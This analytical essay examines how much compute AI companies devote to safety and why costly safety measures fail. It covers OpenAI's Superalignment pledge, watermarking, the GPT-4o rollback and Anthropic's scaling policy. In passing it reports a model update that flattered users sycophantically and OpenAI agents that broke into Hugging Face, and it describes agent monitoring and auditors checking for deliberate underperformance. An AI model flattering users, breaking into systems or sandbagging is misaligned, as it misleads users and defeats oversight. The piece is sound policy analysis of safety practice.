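On July 22, 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They cited Kahn's article in the letter, which is on the website of Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, what steps was it taking, and if not, what was the actual percentage?

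The senators had misdescribed the promise by leaving out the limit to compute secured by July 2023 and by turning superintelligence alignment into AI safety in general. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not just to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. Answering yes let OpenAI avoid the follow-up question, which asked for a number.

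Kwon did refer to resources that OpenAI "had secured", but a reader could easily miss that this excludes computing power secured later. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the promise as 20% of the company's computing resources over multiple years. With the numbers in the table, 20% of the whole fleet for four years would be 800 units, which is ten times the most generous reading of what OpenAI had promised and forty times the least generous.

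Outside critics accused OpenAI of rewriting its promise. They pointed out that the company had announced the team and the compute in the same sentence, and that people inside and outside OpenAI had understood the compute to be for that team. They also argued that, even if the wording allowed OpenAI to wait until 2027, it had violated the spirit of the commitment by refusing the team compute without telling it when to expect any.

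The critics were right about the spirit of the promise but only partly right about its wording. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that other teams might use the compute, so OpenAI did not invent this idea after the team collapsed. But nothing in the announcement supports extending the promise from superintelligence alignment to all safety work. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on dealing with risks such as misuse and bias.

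This matters because much of the older work also improves the product. Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models had become a project for probably more than a hundred people, or even hundreds, across many teams. He also said that the main technique they used made models much more commercially valuable. If OpenAI may count the compute for that work, it can keep a promise that looked extremely demanding in 2023 largely by doing what it would have done anyway.

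The best reading of the announcement is that OpenAI owed the compute to research on superintelligence alignment, whichever team did it. Kahn's evidence doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke that promise, because it covers only one team's compute and the four years don't end until July 2027. Other teams might have been doing the same research with more chips. But it would be strange for a company to refuse compute to its "chief basic research bet" while funding the same kind of research on other teams.

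### Why did the team go without?

OpenAI would almost certainly have agreed to the team's requests for computing power if nobody else at the company had needed the chips. None of the people who spoke to Kahn described any objection to the research itself, and agreeing would have spared the company a good deal of embarrassment. But OpenAI was also training new models and serving a very popular product, and the leaders who turned the team down had to provide chips for that work too.

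Cost explains the missing 20% better than it explains the refused flex requests. A team with 1–2% of the compute could have received 50% more without taking a noticeable share of OpenAI's chips. If the strict version of the critics' claim were true, requests of that size should have succeeded. Chips may have been so scarce that even small amounts hurt, or the requests may have been large. Leaders may also have stopped wanting to help this team at all, in which case it was losing cheap requests as well as expensive ones.

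They might have stopped because they doubted the research. There were reasonable grounds for doubt, even among people who cared about safety. In July 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the pledge as a "real and meaningful commitment" but was deeply sceptical of the plan, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. After Leike's resignation, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach to safety based on rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Altman later told the New Yorker, as quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff".

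All the same, I would not give this explanation much weight.

Altman and Brockman made their statements after the refusals, and nobody has reported that leaders cited doubt as their reason at the time. Leike admitted that no method was ready to run at scale. That would lead a team to ask for little computing power, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI refused the requests the team did make.

The board crisis is a better-supported explanation, although Kahn's sources disagreed about it. Five said that the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, while one said that the problems had been there from the beginning. Both accounts could be largely true, since a shortage in September could have become more severe by January. Only four and a half months passed between the announcement and Altman's firing, which left time for one or two quarterly budgets. If the lone source is right,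 the team was short of compute even while one of its leaders was a co-founder, the chief scientist and a board member, with political capital that very few insiders will ever exceed.

If the other five are right, the team's access to compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing. This fits Shlegeris's model of insiders bargaining with a company of limited political will. Sutskever lost his standing in a fight over who should run OpenAI, not over compute, but his team seems to have suffered for it anyway. The public promise did not protect the team from this, as it should have.

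The pledge failed largely because it was so vague. Without a schedule, leaders could refuse every request in every quarter and still say that the compute would come later, though this doesn't explain why they wanted the chips for other purposes. Suppose OpenAI had instead promised 5 units a year and published the amount delivered every quarter. That would have been a quarter as much compute as the real pledge promised on the most generous reading. But outsiders would have noticed a shortfall within months, and Leike could have pointed to a specific number in each budget meeting, so the team might well have ended up with more compute than it did.

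Cost and vagueness together therefore explain the outcome best, and the loss of Sutskever is the most likely reason things got worse. This was a case of a company refusing an expensive safety measure, even though OpenAI had publicly agreed to it first. As Leike told Wiblin, nobody forced the company to make the commitment. But the announcement was also a recruitment notice for machine learning researchers, so OpenAI could benefit from promising the 20% straight away and had to give something up only when the team asked for the chips.

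## How much computing power do companies give safety work now?

In its 2024 reply to the senators, OpenAI did not say what share of its compute went to safety. Anthropic published its own share in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also published measures of how much of its research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

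About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the single week of July 13 to July 20 went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. For R&D that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was about 12%. This AI-run work is presumably part of the total, so the two shares shouldn't be added together. If the AI-run work used a quarter of the R&D compute, safety's share of the other three quarters would be about 4%.

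Anthropic called its estimates conservative. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If such work took, say, 10% of R&D compute, crediting half of it to safety would raise safety's share from 6% to 11%.

OpenAI's 20% compute overhead for safety monitoring from August applies only to its riskiest work. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

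Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that "long-term, foundational research" accounts for most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). He was answering the charge that OpenAI neglected research unrelated to ChatGPT. His claim isn't a measure of safety compute, because long-term research includes a lot of work on making models more capable.

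| Figure | Use of the compute | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work | Compute for AI R&D | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work | Compute for R&D that AI systems carried out | The same week |
| OpenAI, 20% | Monitoring | Compute for the monitored work, with monitoring as an extra | Announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Superintelligence alignment | All compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |

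### Why the percentages don't compare

Safety research, monitoring and security use compute for different purposes. Research teams use it to run experiments, whose results may not be useful for years. A monitoring system uses compute for as long as the AI it monitors is running. At Anthropic, every action by an agent on the main internal platform goes through an automatic check before it takes effect. Mint reports that another system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that about 50 of those reach a person. Security work protects the company's systems and models from theft or sabotage, and much of it needs engineers more than chips.

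News reports sometimes blur these uses. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic's 6–12% as compute for "safety monitoring", while Soni and Mint call it safety work. Someone who read only Ghaffary's description could conclude that Anthropic spends this compute on watching its agents rather than on research.

The percentages are also shares of different totals. Anthropic's figure is 6% of its R&D compute. That is 1.8% of all its compute if R&D takes 30% of the total, 3% if R&D takes half, and 4.2% if R&D takes 70%. The 3% figure matches the share Shlegeris imagined for his ten insiders, although Anthropic's estimate is deliberately low and leaves out any safety compute outside R&D.

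The share of compute a company reports for safety depends on what it counts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D such as safety research, 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse, and most of the rest for customers. This company could truthfully say that safety research gets 4% of its compute, that safety gets 6% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68), or that safety gets 8% of all its compute if it includes the classifiers.

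OpenAI's overhead has to be converted differently because it is measured relative to the compute used by the monitored work. If that work uses 10% of the company's compute, monitoring it takes about another 2%. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it ran, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17% of the total.

The 2023 pledge is even harder to compare with current figures because it was a share of a fixed stock of compute. If a company's computing power tripled every year, as in the earlier illustration, 100 units in July 2023 would have grown to 2,700 by July 2026. Three percent of that is 81 units, about four times as much as a fifth of the 2023 stock. The company would be giving safety far more computing power than the pledge required in a year, but a much smaller share of its total. That share matters more for judging whether safety researchers win expensive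 safety measures.

A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety work uses 6 of a company's 100 units of compute, and a pause in training then leaves 40 of the other units idle. Safety's share of the compute in use rises to 10%, although safety researchers have no more compute than before. The share falls when a large training run begins.

Safety work also needs more than compute. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges some safety research relies more on human expertise. A team with a small share of the chips may therefore have everything it asked for. We know the Superalignment team did not, because there are accounts of its requests being refused, but Anthropic's 6% figure doesn't show whether anybody there wanted more.

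### Did insiders win the compute they were once refused?

These figures don't show that safety researchers have gained computing power. Anthropic was not the company that refused the Superalignment team, and its July estimate is part of a new series, so it can't show whether safety's share has risen since 2023. That share would have to rise over several periods, under the same definitions, before anyone could call it a gain. Even then, outsiders would need to know whether safety staff had asked for the increase.

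OpenAI's monitoring is better evidence of a change, since the system is new and the company is paying for it. Leike had wanted more monitoring, so in a sense OpenAI has done part of what an insider asked for. But his team had also asked for chips to run experiments, and monitoring doesn't provide them. OpenAI also introduced the system after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when doing risky work without better monitoring would have been hard to defend.

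OpenAI's monitoring is a real safety measure, but it is also an operating cost of doing dangerous work. As models become more capable, a company may need more monitoring just to keep the risk where it was. Its safety spending could then rise every year without its models becoming safer or its safety researchers getting more compute for their own ideas. OpenAI did not rename an old expense, so it would be unfair to call the monitoring relabelling unless the company counted it towards its 2023 pledge, as Kwon's broad reading might allow.

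OpenAI's process for allocating compute does not seem to have changed much either. The Irish Times reported in February that researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests denied, or got too little to test their ideas properly. Image and video generation teams also felt neglected. Chen rejected this description of the company. If it is accurate, safety researchers were not the only people to lose out, and how closely a project relates to the main product may matter more than whether it is about safety. That would still support the critics' view that cost decides these requests, but would make hostility to safety a less likely explanation.

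### What would a checkable pledge contain?

Outsiders can check a resource pledge only if it defines which work counts and the total it is a share of. The pledge also needs a schedule, an auditor and a consequence for falling short. For example, a company could promise to devote at least 8% of all its computing to safety research in every quarter of 2027, not counting the monitoring of systems in use. It would measure this in chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip, so that it couldn't meet the target with its oldest hardware. An outside auditor would publish the result a month after each quarter. If the company fell short, it would have to make up the missing hours before starting another large training run.

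The hardest part of measuring safety's share of compute is deciding how much research counts as safety. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and that a company will know much more about the mixture than a regulator will. It suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

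If companies have to publish their safety research, they might keep their best code and algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5% of compute for safety, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. In its projections, 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to safety and 5% goes to capabilities research, but the safety work still helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. Capabilities research would therefore get twice as much effective compute as its official allocation.

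OpenAI's pledge had no schedule, and the company had a reasonable case for waiting. But a theoretical model gives some reason to commit early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the tested rules that give safety a constant share, committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work is only slightly worse than waiting to find out, unless that research also advances capabilities. This exception is awkward because the same overlap makes it hard to define what counts as safety compute.

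The same model treats the source of the compute as a separate choice. If the company takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it takes it from capability research, they arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays better services for customers. In Gan's baseline, the company moves compute from customers to safety early on. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting danger is smaller. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that a company could do a lot for safety without slowing its capability research if it were willing to lose some revenue.

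### Two proposals from November 2026

In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The index combines a model's results on many tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time of the attack used in the calculation, scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs.

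The threshold of 205 appears to come from comparing AI attacks with nuclear accidents. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. By that assumption, the 36 points between 169 and 205 are about seven doublings, or a factor of nearly 150, so an attack at 205 would do roughly $440–880 billion of damage. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified, and there is little reason to think that damage from attacks tracks a test score so closely.

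A capability threshold is still a better schedule than OpenAI's in one respect, because the company would have to provide the compute when its models became more dangerous, whether or not four years had passed. But 205 points is a late threshold, since the post cites an estimate that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at about 210, only one doubling later by the post's own rule. Companies could also reach 205 with an unreleased model. To measure capabilities, the AI Futures Project wants auditors to see test results for internal models and look for signs that a company has trained a model to do badly on purpose. A pledge like ptd's would need the same protection. It would also need to specify the total that the share is measured against, since a quarter of R&D compute might be only an eighth of all compute.

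ptd calls the demand "obviously, not enough" and defends it as something that companies might accept and that could set a precedent. That is a reasonable argument, but a quarter of all compute would be eight times the 3% in the middle conversion of Anthropic's figure. On the critics' view, companies would refuse it outright. It would be much easier to believe that a company meant to comply if it had to reach intermediate shares at, say, 180 and 190 points.

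Larsen and Dean's proposal is much more precise about measurement. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In the longer version (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log the chip-hours of all its workloads, with details such as the type of chip and the model involved. The published categories would separate safeguard classifiers from safety research, so a company couldn't present the growth of one as growth of the other.

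The paper says its basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argues that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points of total compute, the method would be accurate enough to check a cap on capabilities research but not a promise to spend 4% on safety, because 4% is smaller than the margin of error.

The proposal's main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities R&D, and safety researchers would get only part of what it freed. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19% of compute, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. That would nearly triple the compute for that research. But most of the freed compute would serve customers and earn revenue, so the plan should hurt companies less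 than an equally large shift towards safety research. To be sure of getting more compute, safety researchers would need a minimum share for safety as well as a limit on capabilities R&D.

### Could embedded evaluators do the checking?

Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman has said OpenAI will do the same. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the metrics the company publishes, including how it allocates compute.

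Evaluators with that access could check whether a project was safety research and whether the total left anything out. They could also ask researchers about refused requests, which no published percentage includes. But Anthropic's 6% is a measurement, not a pledge, so the company would break no promise by reporting 3% next year. Evaluators could confirm the fall, but they would have no agreed target to hold the company to.

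The evaluators' independence is also uncertain. According to the Los Angeles Times, Elham Tabassi of Brookings told the Associated Press that the arrangement would be "company-controlled" until the companies settled and published the terms. A company that can end an evaluator's access, or decide what the evaluator may publish, has much control over what outsiders learn.

An earlier outside review shows how this might work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of Anthropic's report and other confidential data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information, while METR could disclose any redactions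 and whether the findings depended on what was missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said the review was separate from the embedded evaluators, so the two may have different terms.

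McCandlish's reasons apply much less to a pledge on compute. Publishing the methods that speed up Anthropic's research could help a competitor copy them, but a competitor would learn very little about how to build a better model from safety's quarterly share of compute. An evaluator could therefore keep the underlying records confidential and still have the right to publish that percentage without the company's approval.

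## When have costly safety requests failed, and do cheap ones succeed?

The share of compute a company gives to safety doesn't show how its leaders respond to a particular request. OpenAI and Anthropic have each passed up safer options. In three of these cases, the company has publicly explained its choice, and an outsider can roughly estimate what it would have given up by choosing the safer option.

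### OpenAI's text watermark

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of a word) from several plausible candidates. The watermark slightly biases these picks according to a secret rule. Readers don't notice, but a program that has the rule can count how often a text follows it. If a long text follows the rule much more often than it would by chance, the model almost certainly wrote it.

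OpenAI built a watermarking tool that teachers could have used to check whether students had written their own essays. The tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had produced enough new text, according to internal documents cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology*. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that people at the company had argued about the tool for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one of the newspaper's sources said, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. OpenAI's leaders were divided, and the company did not release the tool.

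Running the watermark would probably have taken very little compute. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's later watermark for its Claude models adds no tokens, delay or change in price. But OpenAI was worried about losing users. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark, according to The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT*. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, though, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one (Willison, 2024).

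People don't always do what they say in surveys. But if those users had been using ChatGPT as much as everyone else and then cut their use by a quarter, total use would have fallen by about 7%. A loss of that size would make the measure costly for a company competing for users.

After the Journal's article appeared, OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its May post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that people could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between every two words and then deleting it. It also said the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. Although false alarms were rare, checking huge amounts of text would still produce many. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 essays and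 schools checked 50 million, 5,000 students could face a false accusation.

The worry about false accusations is a good reason for caution, and it would apply even if the watermark cost OpenAI nothing. The worry about removal is less convincing. Early in 2024, OpenAI had started attaching a signed record of origin to its images, even though it acknowledged that people could remove the record. An imperfect signal was apparently good enough for images, where OpenAI had no survey suggesting that users would leave. (It did say that fake images and audio were widely considered riskier than fake text, and a signed record can't produce a false alarm.)

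OpenAI has since expanded its use of watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. It extended the work to text on October 5, about three years after its own tool was ready, but only in the European Union and "to comply with the EU AI Act", according to a note on OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Information Age reports that the European rules took effect on August 2 and require providers to make all but very short AI-generated text detectable.

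The law changed the penalty for not having a watermark, and it also gave OpenAI less to lose by adding one, because European users who dislike watermarks can no longer avoid them by switching to another law-abiding provider. This fits the graded version of the critics' claim, although the legal obligation would probably have been enough by itself. The people at OpenAI who wanted to release a watermark can't take much credit for either effect of the law. But Google was already watermarking most of its AI-generated text by August 2026, so the prospect of annoying users doesn't stop every frontier developer from watermarking.

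OpenAI probably held off on watermarking text mainly because of the cost. Its technical objections were real, but they didn't stop it from watermarking text once the law required it. The case is weaker evidence about extreme risks, since a tool for catching student cheating does little to prevent a catastrophe.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty or the users' interests. They flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

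The fullest account of what went wrong is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one stage of training, the model learns to write more of the kinds of responses that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

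Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing a small group of users who had the new version with users who didn't, and the group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back over their doubts, but launched it because the users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

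Waiting would have been a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI. It had released five major updates to the model since the previous May, about one every ten weeks, so two more weeks of testing would not have been a serious delay. It hadn't announced the update in advance, so it had no public deadline to miss. It would have given up two weeks of slightly happier users, which matters to a company that depends on them, but that loss was small compared with the one it feared from the watermark.

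The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI itself called the launch "the wrong call". But the experts had a weak case at the time. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. Even a manager with no interest in profit might have trusted the data over a hunch. The experts were also experienced model designers rather than safety researchers, so this is only a rough test of how much influence insiders have.

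The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. Yet none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. A basic test would have needed a set of prompts, a way to score the responses and a little compute. OpenAI started adding such tests after it withdrew the update.

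### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe was a much more expensive safety measure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to have stricter safeguards in place before going further if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way. The policy described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

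On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

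In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could have provided better evidence, but they took so long that Anthropic had more powerful models by the time they finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but it couldn't do that without knowing whether it had crossed one.

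Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth. It added that one company might not be able to provide the safeguards for its higher levels alone. It cited a report on protecting models from theft by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that stopping top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

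In the new policy, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. Anthropic would then wait until it could match them. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at the same cost or less, the company promises a "significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling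 Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a July revision, keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Cost clearly mattered here, and Anthropic more or less said so. It had introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it doubted that the same would be true of the higher levels. The third level had also become somewhat easier to satisfy, because Anthropic decided that same month that it need not protect its models from theft by technically sophisticated employees. It didn't think the relevant threats warranted that protection. A company that can't build the safeguards required at the higher levels can always comply by not training the model, but complying with the old policy while keeping up with competitors looked impossible.

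However, Anthropic's leaders were not simply overruling its safety staff. The employee who led the rewrite had pushed for it for about a year, and he thinks it will reduce risk. He thinks that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look alarmist, and its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also said that the old policy had created enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models were not dangerous, because the opposite conclusion could have forced the company to pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. If he is right about the pressure, a promise that would be very expensive to keep can make a company's risk assessments less honest.

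Even if all of this is right, the change can still count as evidence for the critics. Anthropic had made a commitment that could have become extremely costly, and it withdrew the commitment before it had to act on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises a company won't follow, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But the case is better evidence about what companies will promise than about what they will do, because in February Anthropic didn't refuse a request to pause, and it has since delayed a training run without being required to.

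### Did companies keep their cheap promises?

These three cases are a small sample, and people remember them partly because something went wrong. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, beginning in July 2023, provide more systematic evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. They include the main frontier developers but also companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which mostly sell other kinds of software.

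The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI. Two of them scored each company on each question, for a total of 480 scores. They agreed on about 76% of these, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

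Wang and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of each commitment, but four of the eight are fairly easy to compare. Publishing information about a model is cheap, and so is a modest bounty programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful so the company can fix the problem, takes skilled staff and can delay a release. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it, can require expensive security and slow everyone's work. The last column below averages the study's scores for the three companies that most clearly count as frontier developers.

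| Commitment | Likely cost | All 16 companies | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Low | 64% | 86% |
| Bounties for reporting flaws | Low | 34% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | Higher | 35% | 89% |
| Security of model weights | Highest | 23% | 56% |

The 23% average for security includes full marks for Palantir, which makes software for governments and companies. Elsewhere, the study gives Palantir zero on security, which would lower the average to 17%, but security comes last with either score.

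Pooled across all 16 companies, the questions yielded 58% of the available points on the two cheaper commitments and 29% on the two more expensive ones. These scores seem to support the graded version more strongly than those of the three frontier developers, which earned 85% and 72%. All of the frontier developers' difference comes from security. On red-teaming, the other more expensive commitment, they did slightly better than on either of the cheaper ones.

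The low security scores may also be misleading. Companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect their models, but they get no credit in the study for measures they keep secret. Several of the 16 companies have few models of their own to protect. So the scores are consistent with cost having a moderate effect, but they aren't enough to show that it does.

The scores for individual questions show more clearly that cheap requests can still fail. All 16 companies reported what their models could do and joined a government-run consortium where they could share information about safety, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. Eight companies got no points for bounties, including Salesforce, which already had a bounty programme but didn't specify that it covered the company's AI. Adding that would have taken one sentence, but Salesforce would then have had to handle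 the extra reports.

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming but none for describing its main model's limitations or suitable uses, which should have been much easier.

One explanation is that companies do cheap things when they benefit from them. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have an obvious commercial reason to describe what their models can do. A list of a model's limitations takes about as long to write, but it doesn't help to sell the model and might put customers off. Reporting some results may be expensive, since a bad safety evaluation could lose a company a large contract. But a paragraph on a model's familiar weaknesses is unlikely to lose it much business, and most of the companies in the study did publish one.

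The watermarking commitment got the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that didn't make images or audio received the points automatically. The eight companies that did still averaged about 84%. The commitment didn't cover text, so OpenAI could get full marks for watermarking even though it wasn't using its text watermark.

### When cost doesn't explain the failure

The cases so far fill three of the four cells in the table of possible outcomes.

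| | Company adopts it | Company refuses, drops or neglects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly measure** | No clear case, though red-teaming by frontier developers comes close | OpenAI's text watermark before the EU required one; Anthropic's general pledge to pause; compute for the Superalignment team |
| **Cheap measure** | Records of origin on OpenAI's images; public reports of what models can do | More testing of the GPT-4o update; a test for sycophancy before launch; bounties at eight companies |

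The cheap failures count against the strict version but don't quite refute it, because nobody has documented a formal request from insiders in any of these cases. OpenAI's testers expressed doubts about the update, but OpenAI doesn't report that they asked the company to withhold it. The White House asked for the bounties. Still, if companies often fail to do cheap things they have publicly promised a government, they probably don't always do the cheap things their own safety staff want.

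Neglect seems to be the best explanation for some of these failures. One way to distinguish it from cost is to see what a company's leaders do once they notice the problem. They should fix a merely neglected problem quickly and without much argument, but if the fix is too expensive, they may discuss it for years and still do nothing. By this standard, OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was neglect, since the company began adding one within a week of withdrawing the update. Its failure to release the text watermark was not neglect, because its leaders knew all about the watermark.

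Companies are more likely to neglect a safety problem when it isn't clearly anyone's job. Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered deliberate misuse. The company reviewed the model's general behaviour less formally, and neither process yet included its researchers' work on emotional reliance. So although some people at OpenAI studied sycophancy, their work wasn't part of how the company approved launches. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

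Anthropic's third level of safeguards, meant to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, required work from many teams, most of which had other priorities. Anthropic had to change its production systems, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests it had blocked, and coordinate with other companies that offered its models. The employee who led the later rewrite of the policy believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a written requirement and an official responsible for seeing it through. He advised that official, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his explanation is plausible. It also fits the objection to *Ten people on the inside* that almost every useful measure creates work for somebody else.

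Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had given their trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority, and found it only at Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer. Other companies may have given their teams authority without publishing it. But a team without authority would probably struggle to get even a cheap measure adopted if the measure depended on other people's work.

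Having an owner helps much less when a measure is expensive. The Superalignment team had two senior leaders and a public promise of compute, but it didn't get that compute. OpenAI didn't release its watermark even though a team had finished building it. A lack of ownership can explain why cheap measures fail, but cost still explains these two failures.

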